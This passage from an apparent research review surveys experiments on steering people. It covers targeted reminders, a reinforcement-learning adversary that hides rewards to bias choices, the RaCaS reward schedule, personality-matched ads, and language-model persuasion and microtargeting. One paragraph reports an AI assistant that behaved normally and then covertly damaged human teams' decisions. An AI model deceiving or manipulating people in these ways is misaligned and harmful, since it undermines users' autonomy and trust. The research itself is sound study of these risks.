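| Students least likely to file without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Students chosen at random | 50% |
| Students with the largest effects according to a causal forest | 68% |
| Students with the largest effects according to a simpler model | About 75% |

Targeting the students predicted to be least likely to file was much less effective than choosing students at random, partly because some had already dropped out of college and reminders did less for them. Targeting the students most likely to file worked well, and the best rule gave priority to those in between. More generally, a weak nudge works best on someone who is already close to acting. Athey and colleagues cite a similar result in marketing from Ascarza (2018), who found that offers aimed at the customers most likely to leave did considerably worse than offers aimed at those with the largest estimated effects.

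The simpler model makes the reasoning explicit. Let p be a student's chance of filing. The model assumes that a reminder adds the same amount, β, to everyone's log-odds:

log[p/(1 − p)] with a reminder = log[p/(1 − p)] without a reminder + β

If β = 0.3, a student with a 50% chance of filing moves to about 57%, one with a 5% chance moves to only 6.6%, and one with a 95% chance moves to 96.2%. The nudge raises the log-odds by the same amount for all three, but it is far more likely to change what the student who started at 50% does. Much of the apparent variation in susceptibility may therefore come from differences in how likely people already were to act.

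None of these rules beat reminding everyone, because the reminder was the only influence the college had to offer and it did not seem to discourage any group. The best rule achieved three-quarters of the benefit with half the messages, which is useful if messages are expensive or students stop reading them.

### Why response is harder to predict than behaviour

A college can use its old records, which show what every past student did, to predict who will file. The records don't contain treatment effects, so to predict those the college has to run a randomised experiment and compare groups of similar students. Each comparison subtracts one uncertain average from another, and the difference is usually small compared with the ordinary variation in behaviour.

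The cost in sample size follows from a short calculation. Suppose N people take part in an experiment, half of them receive the message, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ in both groups. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move an estimate, is:

standard error of the average effect = 2σ/√N

Now divide the participants into two equal types and ask whether the message affects one type more than the other. Each type has only N/2 people, and the uncertainty in both estimates enters the difference between them:

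standard error of the difference between types = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the difference in effects is twice that of the average effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the experiment needs four times as many people to measure the difference as precisely as the average. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, detecting it as clearly takes 16 times as many people.

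In the 2017 trial of 25,167 students, the average effect was 6.4 percentage points with a standard error of 0.6, which put it more than ten standard errors from zero. The effect was about 3 to 5 points larger for students with above-median predicted effects than for the rest. By the formula, that difference has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so even in a trial this large it is only about 2.5 to 4 standard errors from zero.

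Finer distinctions between students are even harder to make. The causal forest in the trial estimated effects directly for students with many combinations of traits, and it overestimated the differences between them. When its predictions for two groups differed by 10 points, the real difference was typically about 5.5 to 8 points. The log-odds model did better because it only had to predict each student's chance of filing, which is comparatively easy, and estimate a single number for the effect of the reminder. In simulations, the more flexible forest did best only when effects varied much more than they seemed to in the trial.

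A large platform can run far bigger experiments. With ten million users and an outcome like the one in the student trial, it could divide people into a thousand groups and estimate the effect in each with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. It could then find groups that respond 5 points more than others, but it could not reliably rank groups whose responses differ by half a point.

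## An adversary that steers choices by timing rewards

The algorithms that assigned pay schemes and reminders made one decision about each person and did not revise it. An adaptive system can make a new decision after every response. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan built one that steers people's choices in simple computer games, usually by controlling when they receive rewards (*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, PNAS, 2020). They call it an adversary because it pursues a goal that they chose and the player doesn't know about.

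### An opponent trained on an imitation of people

In the main game, a player chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, a smiley face means the player earned a cent and a sad face means they did not. The game never shows what the other square would have paid.

Before each choice, the adversary decides whether to put a reward on the left square, the right square, both or neither. It tries to make the player choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Rewarding only the target would make this easy, so the rules require the adversary to put exactly 25 rewards on each square over the 100 trials.

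The adversary could in principle learn by playing against people, but it would need far more games than they could reasonably play, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained it in three steps.

First, they trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to imitate people. The data came from 484 people who had played without an adversary. After each trial, the network takes in which square the player chose and whether it paid, updates an internal state that summarises the game so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network to reduce its total error:

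error = −Σ log(probability the network gave to the choice the person actually made)

The sum runs over every trial of every player. A trial adds 0.22 to the error if the network assigned the player's choice a probability of 0.8, and 0.69 if it assigned only 0.5.

Second, the researchers froze the network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. Before each trial, the adversary receives the network's internal state, the trial number and a count of the rewards it has already placed on each square. It scores a point whenever the network chooses the target. Because it learns to maximise its points over the whole game, it can accept slightly fewer target choices now to get more later.

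Third, the adversary played against real people. The person made the choices, and the network updated its internal state to match the game. The adversary used that state to place the next rewards.

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same network for every player. It had just ten units, according to their supplement, and no information about anyone's age, personality or opinions. It could distinguish players only by their choices and earnings so far.

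### Hiding the other square's rewards

The 157 people who faced the adversary chose its target on 70% of trials on average. With equal rewards on both squares, we might expect about 50%.

The adversary steered players toward the target square mainly by putting rewards on the other square when players seemed about to choose the target, so players usually didn't see those rewards.

In one simulated game, the adversary began by rewarding the target square every time. Once the player had settled there, the adversary started using up the other square's rewards. It also switched to rewarding the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later without driving the player away. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Another simulated player tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go back. In that game, the adversary put a reward on the other square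 just after the player had left it.

A rough calculation shows how much this can mislead a player. Suppose the player chooses the target on 70 trials and the other square on 30. If the other square's 25 rewards fell at random, the player would find seven or eight of them. If the adversary places them only when the player has a 90% chance of choosing the target, the player finds two or three. The player then gets a reward on about 8% of their choices of the other square, although it carries one on 25% of all trials.

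The adversary manipulates players rather than just steering them, because it selects the evidence so that they reach a false conclusion. It does this without lying about any single result, since a player who picks a square with a reward always receives it. Like the Unaware players in the pirates game, these players don't know what their choices lead to. Showing them whether the other square had a reward would presumably ruin the strategy.

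### An adversary built for the wrong kind of learner

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q, of what each option pays. After each choice, it updates the estimate for the option it chose:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

Here α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If Q is 0.5 and α is 0.1, a reward of 1 raises Q to 0.55 and no reward lowers it to 0.45. The algorithm usually chooses the option with the higher Q, but sometimes chooses the other.

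The best strategy against Q-learning was quite different from the best one against people. A few early rewards on the target kept the algorithm choosing it 70% to 80% of the time, as long as the other square gave no rewards. The adversary could hold back most of the other square's rewards until near the end. The researchers then swapped the opponents in simulation.

| Adversary trained against | Target choices by a network imitating Q-learning | Target choices by a network imitating people |
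| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Each adversary lost most of its advantage over 50% when it faced an opponent it wasn't trained for. Against the model that imitated people, the adversary trained for Q-learning beat 50% by 8.1 percentage points, while the adversary trained for that model beat it by 26.4.

Dan and Loewenstein, who devised the game with two squares, found the same weakness in their own simulations in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). Against Q-learning, an adaptive system built for Q-learning reached 70%, but one built for a different model of human choice reached only 52%. That was worse than the 55% reached by a simple rule of thumb, which placed all the target's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last.

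*Learning to Lie* (2025) provides some evidence from people too. In its experiment, an AI assistant behaved normally towards human teams for ten rounds, then tried to damage their decisions for fifteen. For 13 teams, it planned its attack using a model that had learned from data on people's behaviour, and for 12 it used a theoretical model from psychology. The data-driven attack did significantly more harm. The theoretical one also lowered scores, but with so few teams the drop could have been chance (p = 0.12).

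These comparisons test whether an adversary has the right general model of its opponents, not whether a model of one person works on another. The 157 players are better evidence on that point, because the network wasn't trained on any of their choices and the adversary still steered them well. It did somewhat worse against them (70%) than against the imitation (76.4%). This may be because the new players differed from the original 484. The adversary may also have pushed people into situations that were rare in the training data, where the network's predictions were poor.

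### Mistakes and misplaced trust

The same method worked in two other games. In the first, players had to press the space bar when a common "go" shape appeared and do nothing when a rare "no-go" shape appeared. Of the 350 trials, 10% were no-go. The adversary could change only the order of the trials, and it tried to cause as many mistakes as possible.

The 139 people who played against the adversary made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. That is an increase of 23%, but only about two mistakes in 350 trials. The adversary put more of the no-go trials towards the end, when people's attention seemed to fade. It did not bunch them all together, probably because players would then have needed to stay alert only briefly. The analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more mistakes, so it provides little evidence about the least careful players.

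The second was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the player receives 20 units of money and can invest some of it with a trustee. The experimenter triples the investment, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded how 232 people invested when repayments were random, then used these data to train two adversaries to play the trustee.

One adversary tried to earn as much as it could from 209 players. It repaid them generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If a player invested very little early on, the adversary returned up to 75% to encourage them. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

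The other adversary played with 155 people and tried to make both sides earn the same amount. For example, if a player invested 10 units, the trustee received 30 and could return 10, leaving each side with 20. This adversary also built trust early, but it used the larger investments to even out the earnings. The gap between the two sides was significantly smaller than with random repayments. The technique can be used whether or not the goal is good for the player.

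### Following each player or using one fixed schedule

In the squares and trust games, the adversary adapted to each player's choices. In the go/no-go game, its only inputs were the trial number and how many trials of each kind it had used, so it generated everyone's sequence by the same procedure, regardless of how they responded. Its effect was smaller in that game, but the games are too different to conclude that adapting to each player explains the gap.

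A competition run by Dan and Loewenstein provides a better comparison. They invited researchers to submit ways of placing the 25 rewards on each option in the two-choice game. Entries could use a fixed schedule for everyone or a program that responded to each player. The organisers pointed out that a fixed schedule does not adjust for differences between people or for the choices a particular person makes. They tested the entries on 3,521 people, assigning more players to the entries that were doing well.

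*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning program, RaCaS, which was based on the idea that people like to find patterns. At first, every second choice of the target earned a reward, then every third, every fourth and every fifth. If the player chose the other option, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target. The program placed the other option's rewards on trials when the target also carried a reward and the player was likely to choose the target, or saved them for the end.

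The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. According to *Behind RaCaS*, a blog post by one of the designers, the designers' own best fixed schedule achieved about 64% and was not significantly worse than the winning fixed schedule. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered two slightly different versions of RaCaS. One beat the winning fixed schedule by 3 to 8 percentage points and the other by 2 to 7 (95% confidence intervals).

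So a fixed schedule could produce about 14 of the 20 points that RaCaS gained over an even split, without any information about the player. The remaining six points don't measure the value of knowing how people differ, partly because RaCaS also used a different psychological idea. And responding to a player's choices would help even if everybody learned the same way, because their choices would still vary by chance.

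RaCaS, using a few rules, did about as well as the neural network adversary did with its model of human choice. The two systems were tested on different samples of people, so the comparison is indirect. Still, the result suggests that a system can steer people in this game by reacting to their recent choices, without a detailed model of each person.

The players' responses still varied a lot. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a standardised effect of d = 1.16, which implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points around the average of 69.8%. If players' shares of target choices followed a bell curve, about 88% of players would have chosen the target more than half the time. If the choices were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 5 points over 100 choices, so most of the spread must have another source. Some of it may come from players' existing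 preferences for one side rather than from differences in how RaCaS affected them.

### Predicting who resists

A sender would gain more from these differences if it could predict them. In their 2026 analysis, *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues claim that it can. They classify 36% of people as resistant to an adversary that controls rewards, and predict susceptibility from people's prior behavior, with a correlation of −0.60. The International Conference on Machine Learning's website lists the paper without naming a track or workshop, so its peer-review status is unconfirmed.

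Their measure comes from a recurrent network with only four units, small enough for researchers to inspect. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used networks of this kind in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* to study how animals and people learn from experience. If a player keeps choosing the same square and never receives a reward, the network's estimate of the player's log-odds of choosing that square changes a little after each choice, until it settles at a value called a fixed point.

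George and colleagues found that this fixed point was −0.24 in normal play and +1.11 under the adversary. If these are log-odds of choosing the same square again, the chance of doing so settles at 44% in normal play and 75% under the adversary. Players would then have learned to stay with a square even when it stopped giving rewards. The resistant people had fixed points close to zero in normal play, so they were nearly indifferent between the squares.

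A correlation of −0.60 accounts for just over a third of the variation in susceptibility. That would make the baseline a useful predictor, but the correlation may be partly an artefact. George and colleagues report that susceptibility falls by 0.86 log-odds for each unit of log-odds at baseline, which suggests that they defined susceptibility as the fixed point under the adversary minus the fixed point in normal play. If so, the baseline is itself part of the susceptibility measure. Even if the two fixed points were unrelated and varied equally between people, the baseline would correlate at −0.71 with the difference between them.

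A stronger test would record how people play in one session and use that to predict how often they choose an adversary's target in another. George and colleagues propose using their measure to protect users by checking each person's behaviour for signs that someone is engineering their rewards. But if the measure predicts susceptibility, a platform could also use it to select the people who are easiest to steer.

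### Dilemmas chosen to divide two people

Models of individuals can also help a sender who wants people to disagree. For *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* (AAAI 2026), Deng, Wang and colleagues asked 200 people to each answer yes or no to 300 everyday moral dilemmas. They trained a language model on the group's answers, then adjusted a copy for each person. To divide two people, they selected dilemmas on which the pair's models gave opposite answers.

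The pairs disagreed on 43% of these dilemmas, compared with 37% when a model without this training made the selection. In 77% of those disagreements, both people answered as their own models had predicted, compared with 48% for the model without this training. Multiplying these rates gives the share of all selected dilemmas that produced exactly the intended split, which was about 33% for the personal models and 18% for the other model.

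The models were not especially good at predicting individuals. The personal model predicted a person's own answers correctly 63.4% of the time, and the group model 60.2%. If two personal models were each right 63.4% of the time, independently, about 75% of real disagreements would go in the predicted direction. Reaching 77% therefore takes only modest knowledge of each person.

Deng and colleagues describe this as manipulating human behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone changed their answer. The system controlled which dilemmas the participants saw. That could still matter to a committee or an online group, because someone who sets the agenda can emphasise the questions that divide its members without persuading any of them.

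### From 100 clicks to decisions that matter

Few people care whether they click on the left or the right square, so the adversary had no earlier preference to overcome, unlike someone trying to change a voter's party or a smoker's habit. Being steered also cost players only about three cents. Among players who faced RaCaS, those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned about 28 cents in rewards, while the others averaged 24.6 cents. A larger loss might have made them explore more or become suspicious.

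The adversary also controlled everything the players could learn about the two squares. Outside the laboratory, people can share their experiences, read reviews or watch what happens to someone who chose differently. A platform comes closest to this control when it alone decides which of a user's actions earn attention or money, and users can't see what other actions would have earned.

In other respects the games made steering harder than it would be in practice. A real platform does not have to reward both options equally, and it may interact with the same person thousands of times. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that RaCaS may work less well outside the laboratory, but they regard its result as a lower bound on what it could achieve, because they chose several details of the program arbitrarily. That argument supports a lower bound for a better program in the same game, but not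 for more important decisions.

Even in the game, a 70% rate falls far short of control over a particular choice, since a typical player still has about a 30% chance of choosing the other square on any trial. The adversary is most useful to a sender who benefits from the total of many small choices, such as a platform that earns a little from every click.

The experiments measured choices during a single short game and did not follow the players afterwards, so they do not show that the players' preferences changed. Someone who chose the left square 70 times may have liked it no better than the right one, and may have stopped choosing it once its rewards no longer seemed more frequent.

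## Messages matched to personality and politics

The adversary in the two-choice game had no data about its players except their clicks. Advertisers and political campaigns often know someone's age, sex, party and interests before they send anything, and can use this to fit the message to the recipient. Microtargeting means using detailed personal data to choose or write different messages for small groups or individuals. Personality matching means fitting the message to a trait such as extraversion.

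### Ads for introverts and extraverts

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) made personality matching famous with three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target users by personality, so the researchers used Likes, the pages and topics that users had endorsed. They used a database of people who had taken a personality test to pick the Likes whose fans scored highest or lowest on a trait. For example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

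The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for a week. The researchers wrote some ads for introverts and some for extraverts, and showed both kinds to both groups. The campaign reached 3.13 million people and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an ad that matched their personality were 54% more likely to buy than women who saw a mismatched one, but no more likely to click.

That comparison overstates the benefit of targeting, because nobody would send people the wrong ad on purpose. As with the pay schemes, it is fairer to compare targeting with sending everyone the single best ad, and the campaign's published figures make that possible.

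| Purchases per million people reached | Introverts | Extraverts | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introverted ad | 159 | 114 | 136 |
| Extraverted ad | 81 | 144 | 113 |
| Matching ad for each audience | 159 | 144 | 151 |

Matching produced about 11% more purchases than showing everyone the introverted ad would have. Even this gain is uncertain, because it depends entirely on extraverts preferring the extraverted ad. Extraverts made 117 purchases when shown that ad and 90 when shown the introverted one, in audiences of about 800,000 each, a difference that falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

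In the second campaign, for a crossword app, the researchers matched ads to openness, a preference for novelty over convention. Among people low in openness, the ad designed for them led to 9.6 installs per thousand, against 4.1 for the ad designed for people high in openness. But the first ad also did slightly better among people high in openness, with 5.4 installs per thousand against 4.8, so the company could have sent it to everybody and ignored personality.

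The third campaign advertised a puzzle game to an audience that was introverted on average. A relaxing message led to about 15% more installs than the company's usual excited one. Only this audience saw the two messages, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether the relaxing message did better because it suited introverts or because it was a better ad in general. Matz and colleagues report further analyses against the second explanation. They also consider their estimates conservative, because they inferred each person's personality from a single Like.

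Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, raised the more basic objection that Facebook had not assigned people to the ads at random. Some people may have seen more than one version, and the platform tends to show an ad to the users it predicts will respond. Suppose ad A sells to 4% of keen shoppers and 2% of other people, while ad B sells to 3% and 1%. If keen shoppers make up 20% of the people who see A and 80% of the people who see B, A sells to 2.4% of its audience and B to 2.6%, so B appears more effective even though A sells better to both groups.

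The researchers replied that this was very unlikely to explain why matched ads consistently did better across campaigns with different designs. They encouraged others to repeat the work with Facebook's newer A/B testing tools, which compare two versions of an ad. However, the University of British Columbia's Sauder business school describes later research which found that Facebook's A/B tests also lack random assignment. The 2017 campaigns therefore suggest that matching helps, but they don't establish how much.

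They nevertheless became part of the argument about Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data to target voters in the 2016 American election. Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that Kosinski, who never worked for the firm, considered psychological targeting an effective tool of mass persuasion. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the firm had deceived Facebook users to collect their data and profile voters. Britain's Information Commissioner found in 2020 that the firm relied largely on commonly available methods and that some people inside it doubted their accuracy. Neither inquiry measured whether the firm's ads changed anyone's vote.

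### Opponents who move in the same direction

Personality matching works best if a message that attracts one kind of person puts off another. Most of the evidence suggests that political messages don't have such opposite effects. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that people with opposed views tend to move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they receive the same information. For example, a message might raise support for a policy from 30 to 34 on a 100-point scale among opponents, and from 70 to 74 among supporters. The two groups would still be 40 points apart, but both would have moved towards the sender's goal.

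Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found much the same for campaign advertising in 59 randomised experiments published in 2020. The effects were small regardless of message, sender, context or receiver. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) describes small and uniform effects as the consistent finding of political science. In a survey experiment on resistance to COVID-19 vaccines, messages based on science, morality and social norms also shifted people's intentions by the same amount across the population.

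A single message will work on most groups, including those that begin by disagreeing with it, so political variety protects a population from being steered less than we might expect. The false statements by Donald Trump that Republicans came to believe more and Democrats less seem to be an exception. But if the same message is best for nearly everyone, someone who wants to steer a population gains little from targeting.

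Even when messages move every group in the same direction, different groups can respond best to different messages. Suppose one ad moves Democrats by 4 points and Republicans by 2, and another does the reverse. Both ads move both parties the intended way, by an average of 3 points. Showing each party the ad that moves it more raises the average to 4 points, a gain of a third. When effects are small, a difference of a point or two between groups can be relatively large but still easy for researchers to miss.

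Similar averages can also hide differences in how individuals respond that are unrelated to party, age or education. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) criticises research on digital platforms for concentrating on average effects. It cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on mobilisation but affected particular subgroups differently. Parallel persuasion, however, concerns what people think rather than whether they act. Someone on the verge of voting may be easy to mobilise even if their opinions are no easier to change than anyone else's.

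### Choosing an ad from earlier responses

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, directly compared targeting with the best single ad, which was not done in the beauty campaign. According to MIT News, they first surveyed over 23,000 people online, using video ads about either an immigration bill (the US Citizenship Act of 2021) or universal basic income. Each person saw one randomly chosen ad or, in the control group, only basic information about the policy. The researchers then trained a model on the responses to predict which ad would work best on whom.

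In the second phase, over 5,000 new people saw only the basic information, a random ad, the ad that had done best overall, or an ad that the model chose for them using one to four of their characteristics. Choosing an ad by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, was about 70% more effective than giving everyone the best single ad, and using more characteristics added no further benefit.

So targeting worked, but making it detailed and personal did not help. The 70% is relative to the effect of the best ad, so if that ad raised support by 2 points, the targeted ads would raise it by 3.4. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment about a less common kind of campaign.

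The model in this experiment had learned from thousands of people's responses to the same ads, just as the algorithm for assigning pay schemes had learned from workers' output. A political campaign rarely has such data. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company selling products on Facebook can see who bought them and keep improving its targeting, but a campaign seldom gets reliable information about how people voted.

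### Letting a language model guess what will appeal

A language model can write a new message for each person from a description of them, without any record of how similar people responded. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 and 8,587 Americans. Participants reported ten facts about themselves, including their age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote an argument of about 200 words for one of four political positions.

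Some participants received an argument based on up to nine of these facts. Others received one based on false information about them, such as the wrong age or party. Others received one that GPT-4 wrote without any personal information. The table gives the effect of each kind of message, in percentage points, compared with a control group that read nothing.

| Issue | Correctly targeted | Untargeted | Wrongly targeted |
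| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Untargeted messages did better than correctly targeted ones on average, though the overall difference could have been due to chance. On China and NATO, the difference was statistically significant. The reported p-value for the overall comparison implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.9 points for the gain from targeting, so a useful gain is unlikely in this experiment. A 70% improvement on the untargeted messages would have been 4.3 points, which is above that range.

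Wrongly targeted messages were about half as effective as untargeted ones. Identifying people more accurately would not have made targeting worthwhile, because even correct information about them did not improve the messages. Arguments based on nine facts about a person were no more persuasive than arguments based on one.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for these positions may not depend on who is reading. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what different groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes. A model told only that someone is a 60-year-old Republican Methodist might appeal to faith and tradition when the person cares about the cost. Tappin and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the ads on people first. That may explain why targeting helped their system, which had only a few ready-made videos, but not GPT-4, which could write any message.

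The messages date from July 2023, and current models are far more capable. Hackenburg and Margetts expected later models or different methods to show advantages that theirs had missed. Their experiment tested one kind of targeting by an early model, using a single message rather than a conversation.

### Liking a message and changing one's mind

Other experiments with language models from the same period seemed to find the opposite. In the main one, a 2024 study, Matz and another group of colleagues had ChatGPT tailor messages to people's psychological profiles. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* suggests that part of the conflict may come from differences in how researchers define and carry out personalisation. Differences in which outcomes they measure probably explain another part.

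In the experiment closest to real advertising, ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people whose personality scores the researchers already had. Each ad addressed the person's most extreme trait. People who first saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic ad. For Nike sneakers, the difference was about $5 and not statistically significant. Across the project, 30 of 33 effects were in the expected direction and 20 were significant.

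These people only rated how persuasive the ads were or said what they would hypothetically spend. In several of the experiments they compared two ads side by side, which makes it easy to notice that one suits them better. When 320 people saw only one of the two versions for each topic, they still rated matching messages as more effective, but matching had no significant effect on how much they said they would pay or donate.

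People can recognise that a message suits them without being more persuaded by it. In the GPT-4 experiment, people who read correctly targeted arguments were about 4 percentage points more likely to say that the argument would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to them. But their views moved no further than those of people who read the untargeted version.

Perceived persuasion can also make a result seem more important than it is. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) reports four studies of political ads matched to personality. The effects were small, but a simulation suggested that better matching could persuade an extra 2,490 out of every 100,000 people. It counted people as persuaded if their rating of the ad moved past the middle of a five-point scale, so we don't know how many of them would change their vote.

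Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters' Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape* describes a University of Bristol study of ads matched to personality. The original ad asked readers to tell Boris Johnson that vaccines should be available to everyone. For people high in openness, ChatGPT rewrote it as an invitation to join an extraordinary global movement, and for people low in openness, as advice to protect their families and take the traditional approach. Participants judged the version that matched their personality more persuasive. But the two versions make different arguments, so the improvement may not come from style alone.

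Telling people that ads are targeted does not seem to make the ads less appealing. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) used real political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain. In a pilot with 565 people, a pop-up warning before the targeted ads did not significantly reduce their persuasiveness. In Matz's 2024 project, people still preferred matching ads after learning that an AI had written them to suit particular personalities. If matching does change behaviour, disclosure alone may offer little protection.

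Results are less consistent in experiments that ask people for money. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared appeals for donations in two studies. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Appeals personalised to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied the emotional language and apparent personality of a chatbot that asked people to give to charity. These changes affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

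### Personal data in a conversation

An adaptive system might make better use of personal data in a conversation than in a single message. The best-known evidence for this comes from Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had 900 people debate GPT-4 or another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information about its opponent, and that its odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information.

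The 81.2% and 64.4% figures appear to be the same result. Raising even odds (1 to 1) by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, which is a probability of 64.4%. The 64.4% therefore seems to be how often GPT-4 did better than a human debater, not the share of people who changed their minds.

The comparison with a human also changes both the persuader and the information. A model may be more persuasive than a person even without personal data, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that newer systems are more persuasive than expert humans. To measure the value of the data, we need to compare a model that has it with the same model without it.

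*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and instructing it to use a better rhetorical strategy did so by as much as 27%. Personalisation had a smaller effect than either.

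*Tailored to you* (2026) tested three ways of personalising messages using people's demographic data or their initial opinion on the issue. The researchers put this information in the model's instructions, trained the model on personalised examples, and trained a separate scoring system to pick the reply most likely to persuade each person. The effect of personalisation was still small compared with the other persuasion methods, and poor technique is a less likely explanation here than it was for the early GPT-4 experiment.

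*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports experiments that compared fixed messages with conversations, and targeted messages with generic ones. Most versions moved people's attitudes about 2.5 to 4 percentage points away from their initial position. Neither targeting nor conversation was clearly better than a single generic message. In one conversational version, the AI used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for change. This version had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration.

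These results suggest that a sender who wants to move average opinion or win a close majority does not need personal data. A good general argument already moves people who start out opposed to it, and improving that argument has so far worked better than tailoring it. Steering one chosen person is a different problem, because an average gain from tailoring near zero could still include a large gain for a few people whose concerns are unusual. None of these experiments was designed to identify them.

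### From a profile to a history

Most of these systems received a few facts about a person, such as their party, age or personality score. A chatbot with a memory can collect much more. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes two ways to use such information. A system can match the content to the user, as a search engine does when it ranks results by someone's past searches, or it can put the same argument in a familiar context by mentioning the user's job, culture or family. The paper classes many demographic experiments as the second kind. In those experiments, the personal details may have changed the examples in a message more than its reasons.

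A conversation can also reveal which reasons matter to someone. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, includes a case in which a client complains that protests block traffic and bother their friends. The model infers that this client cares about practical results, stops arguing from principle and explains what protests can achieve. In another case, it uses the client's remark that they work as a lab technician. In the benchmark, general replies were often less effective, even when well written. But these are selected examples and don't show how much such inferences would change the minds of a large sample of people.

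Researchers have begun to test richer sources of information about people, such as signals from their bodies. *Sensed but Not Told* studies a persuader that adapts to these signals without telling the person. The paper treats how persuasive people find the system and how far their attitudes move as separate outcomes, which most of the personality experiments did not do.

*Tailored to you* cites an experiment that varied whether an AI could draw on its previous conversations with a user. This memory made no difference to how enjoyable people found the AI or to their social and emotional health, whereas an AI that actively sought a relationship did have some effects on attachment. Neither result shows whether remembering conversations helps an AI change someone's opinion.

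A history of someone's conversations may help a model tailor its messages better than a profile does. A profile describes what sort of person someone is, and the model has to guess how that person will respond. A history may also record which arguments the person accepted, which ones annoyed them and whether they later did what they had agreed to do. This is closer to the evidence that made targeting work for Tappin and colleagues. Researchers could test whether it helps by randomly giving the same model a person's real history, another person's history or none, and comparing how far opinions had moved a month later.

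## Chatbots against expert human persuaders

Personal data adds little to what a chatbot can achieve with a good general argument. To find out how persuasive such arguments can be, a team led by Kobi Hackenburg tested AI systems against laypeople, debaters and professional canvassers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments that the team ran between October 2025 and May 2026. In total, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. The researchers mainly compared average effects, but some results bear on how differently people respond to the same persuader.

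### The contest

In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a partner, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. Software randomly assigned them to a human or an AI who argued for the position, or to a control group that talked to an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. Comparing the persuasion groups with the control group removes any change that comes from chatting to a machine or from answering the same questions twice.

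The human persuaders included 132 laypeople, 87 people selected through a four-round persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations of this kind. The debaters researched their issues in advance, practised on real participants and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

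On average, the AI moved people 13.9 percentage points towards its position. Elite debaters moved them 8.3 points, canvassers 6.9 and laypeople 4.7. No individual human did better than the AI. Within each group of humans, persuaders' effects varied surprisingly little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

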